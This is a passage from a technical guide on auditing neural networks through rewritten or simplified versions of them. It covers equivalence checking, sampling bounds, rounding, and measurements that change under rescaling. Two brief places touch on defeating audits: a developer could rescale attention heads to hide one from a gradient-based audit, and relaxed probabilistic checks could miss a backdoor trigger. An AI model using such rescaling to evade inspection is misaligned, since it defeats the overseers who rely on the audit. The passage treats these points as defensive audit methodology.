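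Across 108 sparse layers in four language models with up to 3 billion parameters, the mixture of decoders gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders. It was also competitive on 34 tests of whether the units corresponded to particular concepts and could steer the model. But an auditor learns less from an expert's description than from a transcoder unit's, because the expert's description may cover when it is active but not the dense activations it acts on. So some of the improvement in accuracy comes from leaving part of the computation in its original, unreadable form.

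Errors matter more when researchers replace every feedforward layer. Anthropic did this in its March 2025 circuit-tracing work with cross-layer transcoders, whose units read from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. The resulting model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore corrected the replacement model. They took the attention patterns and normalization factors from the original model's run on that prompt and added an error term at every layer and token position:

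error = original layer's output − transcoders' reconstruction

The corrected model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. The error terms would guarantee this even if the transcoders always output zero, as the remainder does in parameter decomposition. The match is therefore no evidence that the transcoders' units explain anything.

In the worked example, suppose a transcoder contained only h1. When both inputs are 1, it would give 2 instead of 0, and the error term would be −2. Adding the error term would correct the output, but the step that turns addition into exclusive-or would be in that term, where an auditor can see its size but not its cause. The error terms also come from a single run, so they don't show how the layer would respond to a different prompt. An auditor who uses this method should report how much of the effect on the output passes through the error terms.

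### Replacing a layer with natural-language descriptions

Paulo and Belrose replaced a layer with a transcoder, then asked whether plain-English descriptions of the transcoder's units could replace the calculation that activates them.

An automated system wrote a short description of each of the 32,768 units, based on texts that activated it. A language model, Llama 3 Instruct 8B, then read each description with a passage of text and rated from 0 to 10 how active the unit should be on the passage's last token. The researchers averaged the ratings, weighted by the probability Llama gave each one. Because Llama predicted far too much activity, they rescaled each unit's predictions to match the range and frequency of its real activations. They kept the 32 highest values and passed them to the transcoder's second matrix to calculate the layer's output as usual. Testing this on 10,000 passages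 took about 327 million predictions.

They compared the partly rewritten model with one in which they replaced the transcoder's sparse output with zeros. This is a natural minimum standard, since a description that does no better than zeros adds nothing useful to the model's predictions.

| What replaces the layer | Loss comparable to a Pythia checkpoint trained on |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its real activations | 25% of the data |
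| Transcoder with activations predicted from descriptions | 10–15% of the data |
| Transcoder with its sparse output set to zero | about the same as with predicted activations |
| Transcoder with predictions that were not rescaled | almost no data |

The descriptions thus did little or no better than deletion. When the researchers replaced only some of the units, starting with those whose descriptions had scored best, the result was still close to deleting the same share of units. Choosing units at random gave a worse result. A similar experiment with a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream gave similar results.

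The main problem was false positives. Only 32 units are active on any token, but even if the predictions were right for 99 per cent of inactive units, more than 300 would wrongly appear active. The predictions were actually right for around 80 per cent, which means about 6,500 false positives. Rescaling removed many of these but also removed correct predictions. To keep false positives to about three, the predictions would have to be right for 99.99 per cent of inactive units.

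This is a much higher standard than distinguishing a unit's texts from random ones. Paulo and Belrose suggest writing descriptions from pairs of very similar units, so that each description has to include how its unit differs from the other.

The experiment used a small model and short descriptions. The result was also sensitive to the rescaling, which the researchers could calibrate on only 10,000 predictions per unit. They expect more calibration data to help. The repair test by Tigges and colleagues suggests that descriptions have also improved since January 2025, but that test covered only one neuron, so it doesn't show what happens when thousands of descriptions are used together.

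## Checking that the two models compute the same function

A large rise in average loss, like the one Paulo and Belrose measured, shows that a rewritten model differs from the original, but the two can also differ when the rise is small. Stronger checks exist, though the two strongest work only for some rewrites or for small networks. The table lists the main checks from strongest to weakest.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
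|---|---|---|
| Algebraic proof that the changes cancel | Equal outputs on every input, in exact arithmetic | Bugs in the code that performs the rewrite; rounding |
| Formal equivalence checking | Outputs within a tolerance, or the same answer, for every input in a stated region | Inputs outside the region; usually rounding |
| Largest output difference on a test set | No tested input exceeds this difference | Untested inputs |
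| Rate of changed answers | How often the models choose differently on the tested inputs | Untested inputs; shifts in probability that leave the top answer the same |
| Average loss or accuracy | Similar overall performance on the tested inputs | Changes that cancel out; large differences on rare inputs |

### Proofs and the code that applies them

Reordering, rescaling and rotation each have a short proof that the changes to the weights cancel. For trees, *Towards Formal Explainability* (Schlüter, 2025) builds the translation from steps that each preserve the function, so the translated model must compute the same function as the original. These proofs cover the mathematics but not the auditor's program, which may transpose a matrix by mistake or leave one layer unrotated.

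Automated provers can catch some of these mistakes. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) checks that a plan for splitting a model's training across many processors matches the model's definition. It represents the inputs and weights as symbols and uses a solver to prove that both versions give the same result. It verified plans for Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, taking up to 47 hours. It can handle models this large because the two versions perform the same operations in a different arrangement, so the solver can match them step by step. The proof doesn't cover rounding or the low-level code that carries out each operation.

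*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents Emerge, a tool that compares two working implementations of the same language model. Emerge took under six minutes for a model with 12 billion parameters. It proves simple steps with a solver but can only test complex ones on random inputs, so a verdict of "equivalent" rests partly on testing. It found 10 of 13 known bugs, and two of the three it missed were in branches that the test inputs never reached. It also found eight new problems. One was a missing scaling step in an implementation of Qwen1. The step applies only to long texts, so tests on shorter texts would not have revealed the error.

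Neither group applied its tool to rewrites made for auditing. Emerge looks for weights that one implementation has transposed, reshaped, split or joined, so it would need extra rules to recognise a rotated residual stream.

### Formal equivalence checking

If no algebraic proof is available, a program can sometimes prove that two particular networks agree. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of agreement. Two networks are ε-equivalent on a region of inputs if their outputs differ by less than ε everywhere in it. They are Top-1 equivalent if they always give the highest score to the same answer. Networks can be ε-equivalent without being Top-1 equivalent, because scores of 1.00 and 0.99 can become 0.99 and 1.00 with a change of 0.01 in each. If every score can move by up to ε, the top answer is guaranteed to stay the same only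 when it leads by more than 2ε.

Suppose someone replaces h1 in the worked example with ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), the mistake that DUNE avoids by adding subunits before applying ReLU. The two networks give identical outputs when both inputs are between 0 and 1, but at (1, −1) the original gives 0 and the rewritten network gives 1.

A formal check of this rewrite could cover all inputs between −1 and 1. Each new ReLU term is between 0 and 1 there, and h1 is between 0 and 2, so the difference must be between −2 and 2. This bound is valid but loose, since the true difference is between 0 and 1. With a tolerance of 1.5, the check would raise a false alarm.

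The program can then split the region by the signs of x1 and x2. Where both inputs have the same sign, the formulas cancel and the difference is 0. Where the signs differ, h1 and its replacement are both between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1. This proves equivalence for a tolerance of 1.5. With a tolerance of 0.5, the program would keep splitting until it found a real counterexample such as (1, −1).

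This strategy is called branch and bound. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a verifier can tell a false alarm from a real violation by running the network on the suspected counterexample.

Checking equivalence is difficult because each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, as with decision trees. Teuber and colleagues proved that checking Top-1 equivalence of ReLU networks is coNP-complete, as was already known for ε-equivalence. No known method therefore avoids exponential running time in the worst case. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), a verifier must either have this worst-case running time or use faster approximations that leave some questions undecided.

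Similar weights make the problem easier. If a and a′ are the two networks' activations in one layer, and W and W′ the weights that follow, then

aW − a′W′ = (a − a′)W + a′(W − W′)

A program can use this formula to track the difference between the networks layer by layer, instead of bounding each network separately and subtracting at the end. Both terms stay small if the weights are nearly equal, so this method suits quantization and light pruning. If a rewrite reorders or splits neurons, the weights are no longer similar unless the auditor first lines up the two networks.

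VeryDiff, a tool by Teuber and colleagues, works this way. It proved ε-equivalence in 352 cases on pruned classifiers of handwritten digits with up to three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, while a leading general-purpose verifier proved it in 175. Each case covered only small changes to one image. The general-purpose verifier found more counterexamples (110 to VeryDiff's 62), probably because it also searches for them with adversarial attacks.

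Larger networks can be checked if fewer inputs vary. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) compared an image classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons to pruned versions of it, allowing only 30 pixels to change. With 1 per cent pruning, an existing worst-case method proved that the outputs stayed within 0.015 of each other as long as no pixel value moved by more than 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. *SimCert* extended this limit to 0.50 by requiring agreement on only 99.99 per cent of the allowed inputs. The relaxed guarantee is reasonable for a developer worried about occasional errors, but it could miss a backdoor, whose trigger may occupy far less than one ten-thousandth of those inputs.

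Language models are far beyond this range. Even the smallest Gemma 3 model has more neurons, and its attention layers aren't piecewise linear. The proofs for small networks also have a gap. Teuber and colleagues note that current equivalence verifiers offer no principled argument that their proofs hold under rounding.

A check can cover more inputs if it requires agreement only where the original model is confident. If the original's probability for an answer is at least δ, that answer's score leads every other by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). For δ = 0.9 the lead is at least about 2.2, so the rewritten model must give the same answer if none of its scores differs from the original's by more than about 1.09. VeryDiff proved this kind of equivalence in 77 cases on classifiers of particle collisions, compared with 18 for the general-purpose verifier. But confidence-based equivalence doesn't cover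 uncertain answers, which compression is most likely to change.

### What a sample of inputs can show

For large models, the auditor usually has to rely on tests. If the two models disagree on a share p of inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n samples show no disagreement, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the disagreement rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 samples, that still allows about 300 disagreements in a million queries. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million samples without a disagreement.

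The same reasoning applies to the size of differences. If the largest difference in 10,000 samples is 0.02, we can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 3 in 10,000 inputs have a larger difference. But the sample gives no limit on how much larger those differences could be.

The bound requires independent samples from the inputs that the claim is about. Ten thousand tokens from 20 documents don't count as 10,000 independent samples, because tokens in the same document resemble one another. The bound also doesn't cover inputs that an attacker chooses, and it may stop applying if users' inputs change after release.

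For the faulty rewrite of the worked example, the choice of samples matters far more than their number. The networks disagree exactly when the inputs have opposite signs, so a billion samples between 0 and 1 would show no difference. If the samples were drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1, about half would show a difference, and five would miss the fault only about 3 per cent of the time.

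Counting changed answers can miss changes that show up in the largest difference between the two models' outputs. If the rewritten model raises the probability of a harmful answer from 1 to 40 per cent, the top answer may stay the same, but a system that samples its answers will give the harmful answer much more often.

Average scores discard even more information. *AdNanny* (2026), which describes a language model for advertising, compares two implementations of a DeepSeek model partly by their benchmark scores. They scored 86.62 and 87.26 per cent on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and the paper treats such results as confirming "functional parity". The two implementations could still have produced different results on up to 26 per cent of the problems. The comparison may be adequate for checking training software, especially as the developers also matched the individual operations,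 but it would be weak evidence in an audit.

Breaking an average down by type of input can reveal differences that the average hides. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that smooth curves of average loss during training hide sudden changes in particular skills, which become visible when researchers separate the loss by type of example.

### Rounding errors and long texts

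Even a correct exact rewrite usually gives slightly different numbers. Computers store most fractions inexactly and round after each operation, so the order of additions can matter. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding that to 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. Adding the small numbers to 1 separately gives 1, because the total rounds back down to 1 each time. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result.

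Rewriting can also introduce rounding error when the new weights are stored. In the three-neuron version of the worked example, BF16 stores the weight ⅓ as about 0.334. Even if the rest of the calculation is exact, the input (1, 0) then gives 1.002 instead of 1. Multiplying or dividing by two causes no rounding error, because computers store numbers in binary. A rotation changes almost every weight, so the auditor should calculate and store the rotated weights in a more precise format.

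Because of rounding, a model can produce different outputs from the same input. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that processors may add the same numbers in a different order depending on which other requests they are handling. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that different generations of graphics processor handle the intermediate sums differently, and that the worst-case error grows with the number of terms in the sum.

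Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The models always chose the most likely token, so in exact arithmetic each model would have given the same answers under all 12 combinations. The table shows how much the results of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, varied on a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Format | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Average standard deviation of answer length (tokens) |
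|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 | 9,190 |
| FP16 | 5.74 | 5,990 |
| FP32 | 0 | 0 |

Such large effects come from near ties between possible next words. At one point, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent, while another gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. Once the two runs chose different words, each continued from a different text, so the differences could grow.

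These ties are more likely to occur in long answers. If rounding changed one token in a thousand, independently of the others, two runs would match for 2,000 tokens only about 14 per cent of the time. A difference between complete answers is therefore poor evidence that a rewrite is wrong. A better test is to give both models the same text and compare their probabilities for each next token, so that an early difference can't affect later comparisons.

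Lu and colleagues point out that rounding can also hide real errors, because a small bug may look like numerical noise. To separate the two, the auditor can repeat both the rewrite and the comparison in FP32. FP32 rounds about 65,000 times more finely than BF16, so a difference that hardly shrinks probably comes from an error in the rewrite. The auditor can also run the original model on different hardware to see how much its outputs vary without any rewrite.

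### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

An approximate rewrite may match the original model on familiar inputs but differ from it on others. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024; first released in December 2023) showed this in small transformers. The researchers trained two-layer models to predict the next bracket in sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. They scored the models on closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening one.

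The original models were almost perfect on familiar arrangements of brackets and on new ones. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, they were right about 75 per cent of the time. Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second attention layer in three ways:

- They kept only the directions in which the queries and keys varied most, measured on 1,000 training sequences.
- They sorted the queries and keys from the same sequences into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of the nearest cluster.
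- They made the head attend only to the single position with the highest score, which required no data.

With only four of the 32 dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements, but it often differed on new ones, which the original still handled almost perfectly. Clustering had the same effect. The simplified queries and keys seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but to lose details the model needed on harder sequences.

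The version that attended to a single position was instead slightly more accurate than the original on the test with deeper nesting, and it matched the original on all the others. An auditor who studied this version would have overestimated the original, a mistake that can hide a failure. Studying the low-dimensional version would have led the auditor to underestimate the original, which can hide a dangerous ability.

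For the second task, predicting the next character of computer code, the researchers trained four-layer models on Java functions and reduced the dimensions of one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data. The gap was largest for predictions that depend on a precise earlier detail, such as repeating a name. Simplifying one head, which appeared to copy words from earlier in the text, reduced agreement on repeated words to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in the other languages. Java functions with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

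The researchers used small models and simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that fitting the simplification to more varied data could narrow some gaps, but the simplified component could still lack a feature that varies little but matters on unusual inputs.

In later work on pruning, many of Drori's circuits failed on new combinations of names, but Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit correctly predicted the full model's mistakes on very long lists. A simplified model can therefore match the full model on unfamiliar inputs, but matching it on familiar ones isn't enough to show that it will.

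### A testing procedure

The claim under audit should determine the test inputs. To test the claim that a loan-scoring model ignores postcodes, an auditor needs pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode. For a claim about a chatbot's refusals, the inputs should include harmful requests and attempts to get around the safeguards, as well as harmless requests that look similar. The test still needs a random sample of ordinary use, because the sampling bound applies only to that sample.

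The auditor should then add unusual inputs, such as very long texts, rare languages, gibberish and values outside the normal range. The auditor should also search for inputs that make the two models differ as much as possible, using varied starting points. In the faulty rewrite of the worked example, a search that follows the gradient of the difference does not move from (½, ½), because the difference is zero at all nearby points. A search that starts at (½, −0.2) soon finds larger differences.

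The auditor should choose tolerances based on the claim, before seeing the results. Suppose the claim is that changing the postcode moves a loan score by less than one point. If the two models' scores never differ by more than 0.1, the postcode's effect in the original can differ from its effect in the rewritten model by at most 0.2. The effect in the rewritten model must therefore be below 0.8 to support the claim. If the scores could differ by 0.5, even an effect of zero in the rewritten model wouldn't be enough.

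The auditor should report the largest difference and the input that caused it, the average difference for each type of input, how often the answer changed, and the numerical format and hardware used. If a difference exceeds the tolerance and persists in FP32, the auditor can correct the rewrite or limit the claim to a region where the models agree. In either case, the auditor needs new test inputs, because the old ones have already influenced the result.

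## Checking whether the audit's measurements depend on how the model is written

If a measurement differs between two forms of a network that compute the same function, it describes the form and not the function. An auditor with an exact rewrite of the network can therefore test the audit's measurements by comparing their results on the two forms.

The worked example's h2, for instance, has the rescaled form k2 = ReLU(2x1 + 2x2 − 2), which leaves the network's output unchanged. When both inputs are 1, some common measurements of the neuron are:

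| Measurement | h2 | k2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 2 |
| Outgoing weight | −2 | −1 |
| Gradient of the output with respect to the outgoing weight | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient of the output with respect to each incoming weight | −2 | −1 |
| Gradient of the output with respect to x1 | −1 | −1 |
| Change in the output after removing the neuron | 2 | 2 |

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as a given number increases. The two forms agree only on the last two rows. k2 would seem twice as important as h2 if judged by its activation, but half as important if judged by its outgoing weight.

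### A test that uses an exact rewrite

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, developed this idea into a test for measurements based on gradients. Researchers often rank attention heads by the size of the loss's gradient with respect to each head's weights, and treat the heads with the largest gradients as the most important. The test has five steps:

1. Copy the model and apply an exact rewrite to the copy, such as multiplying each head's query weights by a number c and dividing its key weights by c, with a different c for each head.
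2. Run both models on the same inputs. If the outputs differ by more than rounding can explain, the rewrite is faulty and the test is invalid.
3. Repeat the measurement on both models and compare the sizes and rankings.
4. Compare the decisions that follow from the measurement, such as which heads to study or remove.
5. Repeat the comparison with a measurement that the rewrite cannot affect.

The fourth step is necessary because a rewrite can change the decisions based on a measurement even when it barely changes the ranking. When Kim rescaled heads in DistilBERT, a small language model, the order of the test examples by gradient size hardly changed (an average rank correlation of 0.998). But the gradients grew, and about 19 per cent of the examples crossed a fixed threshold.

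Kim recommends three ranges for c: 0.5 to 2, 0.25 to 4, and 0.125 to 10. A measurement that fails only in the widest range may still be usable if the auditor states how the scale was set. One that fails in the narrowest range needs correcting or replacing.

### Why any ranking is possible

Multiplying the query weights by c divides their gradient by c, and dividing the key weights by c multiplies theirs by c. If a is the squared size of the key gradient before rescaling and b that of the query gradient, the head's combined score S satisfies

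S(c)² = a c² + b/c²

Suppose one head has a = b = 1 and another has a = b = 4. With c = 1, their scores are √2 ≈ 1.41 and √8 ≈ 2.83, so the second head seems more important. Rescaling the first head with c = 3 raises its score to √(9 + 1/9) ≈ 3.02, which is higher than the second head's, without changing the model's outputs.

A head's score can't fall below √(2√(ab)), but it has no upper limit. Kim uses this to prove that rescaling can produce any ranking of the heads without changing the function, if each head can have its own c and no gradient is zero. To do this, Kim picks target scores in the desired order, all above the highest of the heads' minimum scores, and solves for each c. This procedure exactly reversed the ranking of 12 heads in a layer of DistilBERT, using values of c between 0.159 and 4.53, and didn't change any predictions. In models with grouped-query attention, the theorem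 applies to whole groups of heads.

The theorem also means that a developer could hide a head from an audit that relies on raw gradients. Rescaling the other heads would lower that head's rank without any change a user could notice.

### How much the rankings change in trained models

Kim ran 66 tests on attention layers in text classifiers, using the widest range of c. The median overlap between the top three heads before and after rescaling was one third, so typically two of the three changed. Two random sets of three heads out of 12 would overlap by a quarter on average. In a larger set of tests on DistilBERT, the average overlap fell from 0.79 with the narrowest range to 0.51 with the widest.

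The most striking case is a version of the language model ELECTRA that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Kim removed the 15 per cent of heads with the smallest gradients (22 of 144). The original and rescaled forms made the same predictions before pruning, with an accuracy of 95.18 per cent, and their lists of heads to remove had 18 in common. After pruning, accuracy was 50.92 per cent with the original form's list, about what guessing would give, and 94.84 per cent with the rescaled form's list. The original form's list included every head in the last layer, and the rescaled form's list included all but two of them.

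This was the largest gap in 14 such tests. In the narrowest range, pruning three RoBERTa classifiers the same way produced gaps of 0.4, 0.5 and 17.9 percentage points.

These tests don't show that gradient rankings are this unreliable in models nobody has rescaled. In eight public models, Kim needed factors of only 0.837 to 1.077 to make the paired weights equal in size, well inside the narrowest range. But some quantization methods rescale weights, and an auditor's own rewrites may do so too.

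Activations can mislead in the same way. Some pruning methods remove the neurons whose activations vary least. Over the four binary inputs of the worked example, this rule would remove h2 from the original network but h1 from the rescaled one:

| Score | h1 | h2 | k2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activation | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Variance times squared outgoing weight | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

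The second score doesn't change, for the same reason that Wanda's doesn't. In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee (2026) compared the two scores on an image classifier. Asiaee rescaled 256 units by random factors between 0.01 and 100, and selected the higher-scoring half before and after rescaling. With variance alone, the two selections shared 35 per cent of the units that appeared in either, while two random halves would share about a third. With the second score, the selections were identical every time.

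### Which measurements survive

Whether a measurement survives depends on the rewrite:

| Measurement | Rescaling heads or neurons | Rotating the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient with respect to the input | Same | Same |
| Effect of removing a whole head | Same | Same |
| Effect of removing one neuron | Same | Same |
| A neuron's activation | Changes | Same |
| A single coordinate of the residual stream | Same | Changes |
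| Size of the gradient for a head's weights | Changes | Same |
| A single weight | Changes | Changes |

The last column assumes that any learned normalization scales have already been merged into the weights, because merging them can change the sizes of weights and gradients.

Input gradients stay the same under a function-preserving rewrite because they depend only on the function. In a language model, however, they are taken with respect to each token's embedding vector, so a rotation changes the individual entries of a token's gradient but not its length.

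Some methods of attributing an output to its inputs depend on how the network is written. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) proposed that such methods should give identical results for networks that compute the same function. Gradients meet this requirement because the chain rule gives the same answer however a network divides its calculation into steps. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation use finite differences instead of gradients and can give different results. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP and SmoothGrad among the methods that meet the requirement.

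*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that no operation in the residual stream singles out its axes, so measurements of individual coordinates can depend on how the model is written. Measurements of individual neurons depend on this less, because neurons can't be rotated freely.

Rescaling and rotation don't change the results of removal tests, but splitting a neuron does. In the three-neuron version of the worked example, the auditor has to remove both copies of h2 together to get the same result as removing h2 from the original.

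Comparisons between layers need their own check. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) used the Jacobian lens, which gives each layer a matrix summarising how small changes in its residual stream affect the final layer's. Mazaheri doubled the stream of Qwen3.5-9B from layer 20 onwards, adding a multiplication step to keep the function the same. The average diagonal entry of layer 19's matrix doubled, while no output score moved by more than 0.000014, so the size of the matrix is not evidence of a layer's influence. Mazaheri instead used the lens to rank words after the final normalization, which removes the scale, and these rankings barely moved. The check had to run in FP32 because rounding in BF16 shifted the numbers by about 3 per cent.

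### Balancing, invariant scores and removal

Balancing puts every pair of weight matrices into a standard form before the auditor measures anything. If a head's query weights have a total size of 3 and its key weights 12, multiplying the query weights by c = √(12/3) = 2 and dividing the key weights by c makes both sizes 6. Every rescaled copy of the head ends up with the same weights, so existing measurements give the same result for all copies. In all 14 of Kim's whole-model pruning tests, balancing made the two lists of heads identical.

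A consistent list isn't necessarily a good one. When Kim pruned a RoBERTa classifier in four rounds, both balanced copies ended at 88.24 per cent accuracy, slightly below the unbalanced copies, which reached 89.22 and 89.95 per cent.

The alternative is to use a score that rescaling doesn't change. For rescaled heads, the size of a weight matrix multiplied by the size of its gradient works, because one shrinks by the same factor as the other grows. This score needs no extra run of the model, and it gave the same top three heads in all 66 of Kim's tests. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) derives a similar criterion for pruning single weights.

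Even a score based only on weights can avoid the problem. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures how far a head's attention scores can depend on the distance between tokens. If G(d) is the head's query-key product at distance d, the score is the average over several distances of

‖G(d) − G(0)‖² / ‖G(0)‖²

Rescaling the query and key weights leaves G unchanged, so it can't affect the score. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, induction heads tended to have low scores, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. A low score is useful for finding candidate induction heads, but it doesn't prove that a head is one.

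Adding the same constant to all of one token's attention scores can also change Bento's score, even though the token's attention pattern stays the same. An auditor who calls a score invariant should therefore state which rewrites don't change it.

Balancing and scale-free scores also don't help when a rewrite mixes components. Developers often fine-tune a model by adding a low-rank adapter, a correction to a weight matrix that is the sum of a few simple parts. The same correction can have different parts:

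(1 0; 0 1) = (1 0; 0 0) + (0 0; 0 1)

(1 0; 0 1) = (1 −10; 0 0) + (0 10; 0 1)

Removing the first part changes the matrix by a total size of 1 in the first version and about 10 in the second. Kim proves that this effect has no upper limit. Kim also offers a gradient score that depends only on the adapter's complete correction, so it can't rank the adapter's parts.

Removal tests come closest to showing what an auditor usually wants to know, which is whether the model's behaviour depends on a component. They need an extra run of the model for each component, and they gave the same top three heads in all 66 of Kim's tests. But *HydraHead* (2026), a paper on selecting attention heads, cautions that removing one head understates its role if a backup head takes over. Removing suspected backups at the same time can reveal this. Precision also matters, because BF16 can give clearly different heads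 the same score.

### Whether the form is itself evidence

An auditor might object that facts about how the model is written are useful, because training produced that particular form and its details may hold clues to the mechanism.

There is some evidence for this view. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) notes that individual coordinates of the residual stream have special significance in practice, though in theory they should not. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, a training algorithm that adjusts the step size separately for each coordinate. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) compared nine training algorithms and found that those that treat coordinates separately in this way differed, without exception, from those that don't.

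The resulting coordinates carry some meaning. When de Varda and colleagues matched individual axes of language models to brain scans, randomly rotating the axes lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. The drop was consistent across all 12 models, but the correlations were weak even before rotation.

However, some features of the form reflect the training algorithm more than the mechanism. *S2D* (2026) argues that the extreme values in a few coordinates are mostly a by-product of Adam, and cites work in which rotating the coordinates removed them without harming performance. The relative size of paired weights also seems uninformative about the mechanism. Kim fine-tuned DistilBERT to classify film reviews and tracked this ratio in every head. Accuracy rose from 51 to 90 per cent, while the median and maximum ratios stayed the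 same to three decimal places.

The objection is strongest when an audit compares a model before and after further training, as Shone and Dunlap did. In other cases, a large gradient or an unusual coordinate is a reason to investigate a component, and a removal test can then show whether it affects the behaviour being audited. The auditor should take these measurements from the original model before rewriting it, and ask the developer whether anyone has rescaled or rotated the weights since training.

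## What findings about the rewritten model show about the original

An auditor who finds something in a rewritten model still has to show that it holds for the original. How much this takes depends on the kind of claim:

| Kind of claim | Example from the worked example | What it needs to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| About outputs | The output is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1 | Both models agree on the inputs that the claim covers |
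| About interventions | With both inputs at 1, switching off h2 raises the output from 0 to 2 | A map that pairs each intervention on one model with an intervention on the other that has the same effect |
| About mechanism | The network adds its inputs before doing anything else | A correspondence between the models at every internal step |
| About absence | No neuron reacts differently to (0, 1) and (1, 0) | Coverage of everything in the original, including any remainder that the rewrite leaves unexplained |

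### Same outputs, different mechanisms

The network for |x1 − x2| from the section on distillation gives the same outputs as the worked example when each input is 0 or 1. But its two neurons, d1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and d2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), behave differently from h1 and h2.

| x1 | x2 | h1, h2 | d1, d2 | Output of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
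| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Suppose the worked example is the original and an auditor studies the other network instead. Claims about the outputs on the four binary inputs carry over, but claims about other inputs may not. At (½, ½), the worked example gives 1 and the other network gives 0. Claims about interventions fail even on binary inputs. With both inputs at 1, switching off d1 or d2 doesn't change the other network's output, but switching off h1 or h2 changes the worked example's output to −2 or 2, respectively. The auditor would also report that the original compares its inputs, when it adds them.

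Now suppose that |x1 − x2| is the original and the auditor studies the worked example. The neurons in the worked example respond identically to (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the auditor would conclude that the model doesn't encode which input was 1. But the original does encode this, in d1 and d2. The mistake would be serious if the inputs stood for two groups that a loan applicant might belong to.

Trained networks with equal accuracy also differ internally. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 small networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. They then copied neuron activations from a run on one sequence into a run on another, looking for the smallest set of neurons that changed the second run's answer to the first's in more than 90 per cent of cases. All the networks were 100 per cent accurate, but ten needed two neurons,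 nineteen needed three and one needed four. Three language models from one family recalled capital cities with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy, but the model with 1.5 billion parameters needed two attention heads to do so, while the models with 0.5 and 3 billion needed three.

The same goes for a distilled student that only agrees with its teacher's outputs. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) treat audits of a student as only indirect evidence about its teacher. They found that most of the benefit disappeared when the student and teacher didn't share a base model.

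### Taking a finding back through an exact rewrite

An exact rewrite avoids this problem if the auditor knows how the internal quantities of the two models are related. The auditor can derive this relation from the changes to the weights instead of inferring it from outputs.

Take the rotation of a two-dimensional residual stream from the section on internal coordinates. A concept lay along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the rotation made it the first coordinate. After one neuron had written to the stream, it held (3.4, 4) in the original and (5.24, −0.32) in the rotated model. Suppose that the original then adds the two coordinates to get a score. The rotated model gets the same score with the weights 1.4 and −0.2. The auditor removes the concept from the rotated model by setting the first coordinate to zero, and then translates this intervention back:

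| | Rotated model | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| Stream before | (5.24, −0.32) | (3.4, 4) |
| Score before | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Stream without the concept | (0, −0.32) | (0.256, −0.192) |
| Score without the concept | 0.064 | 0.064 |

The score therefore depends almost entirely on this concept in the original too. But the matching intervention changes both of the original's coordinates. Setting only the first one to zero would give (0, 4) and a score of 4, which tests the effect of that coordinate rather than the concept. In general, setting the concept to strength c in the original means replacing the stream x with x + (c − x·v)v, where v is the concept's direction (with length 1).

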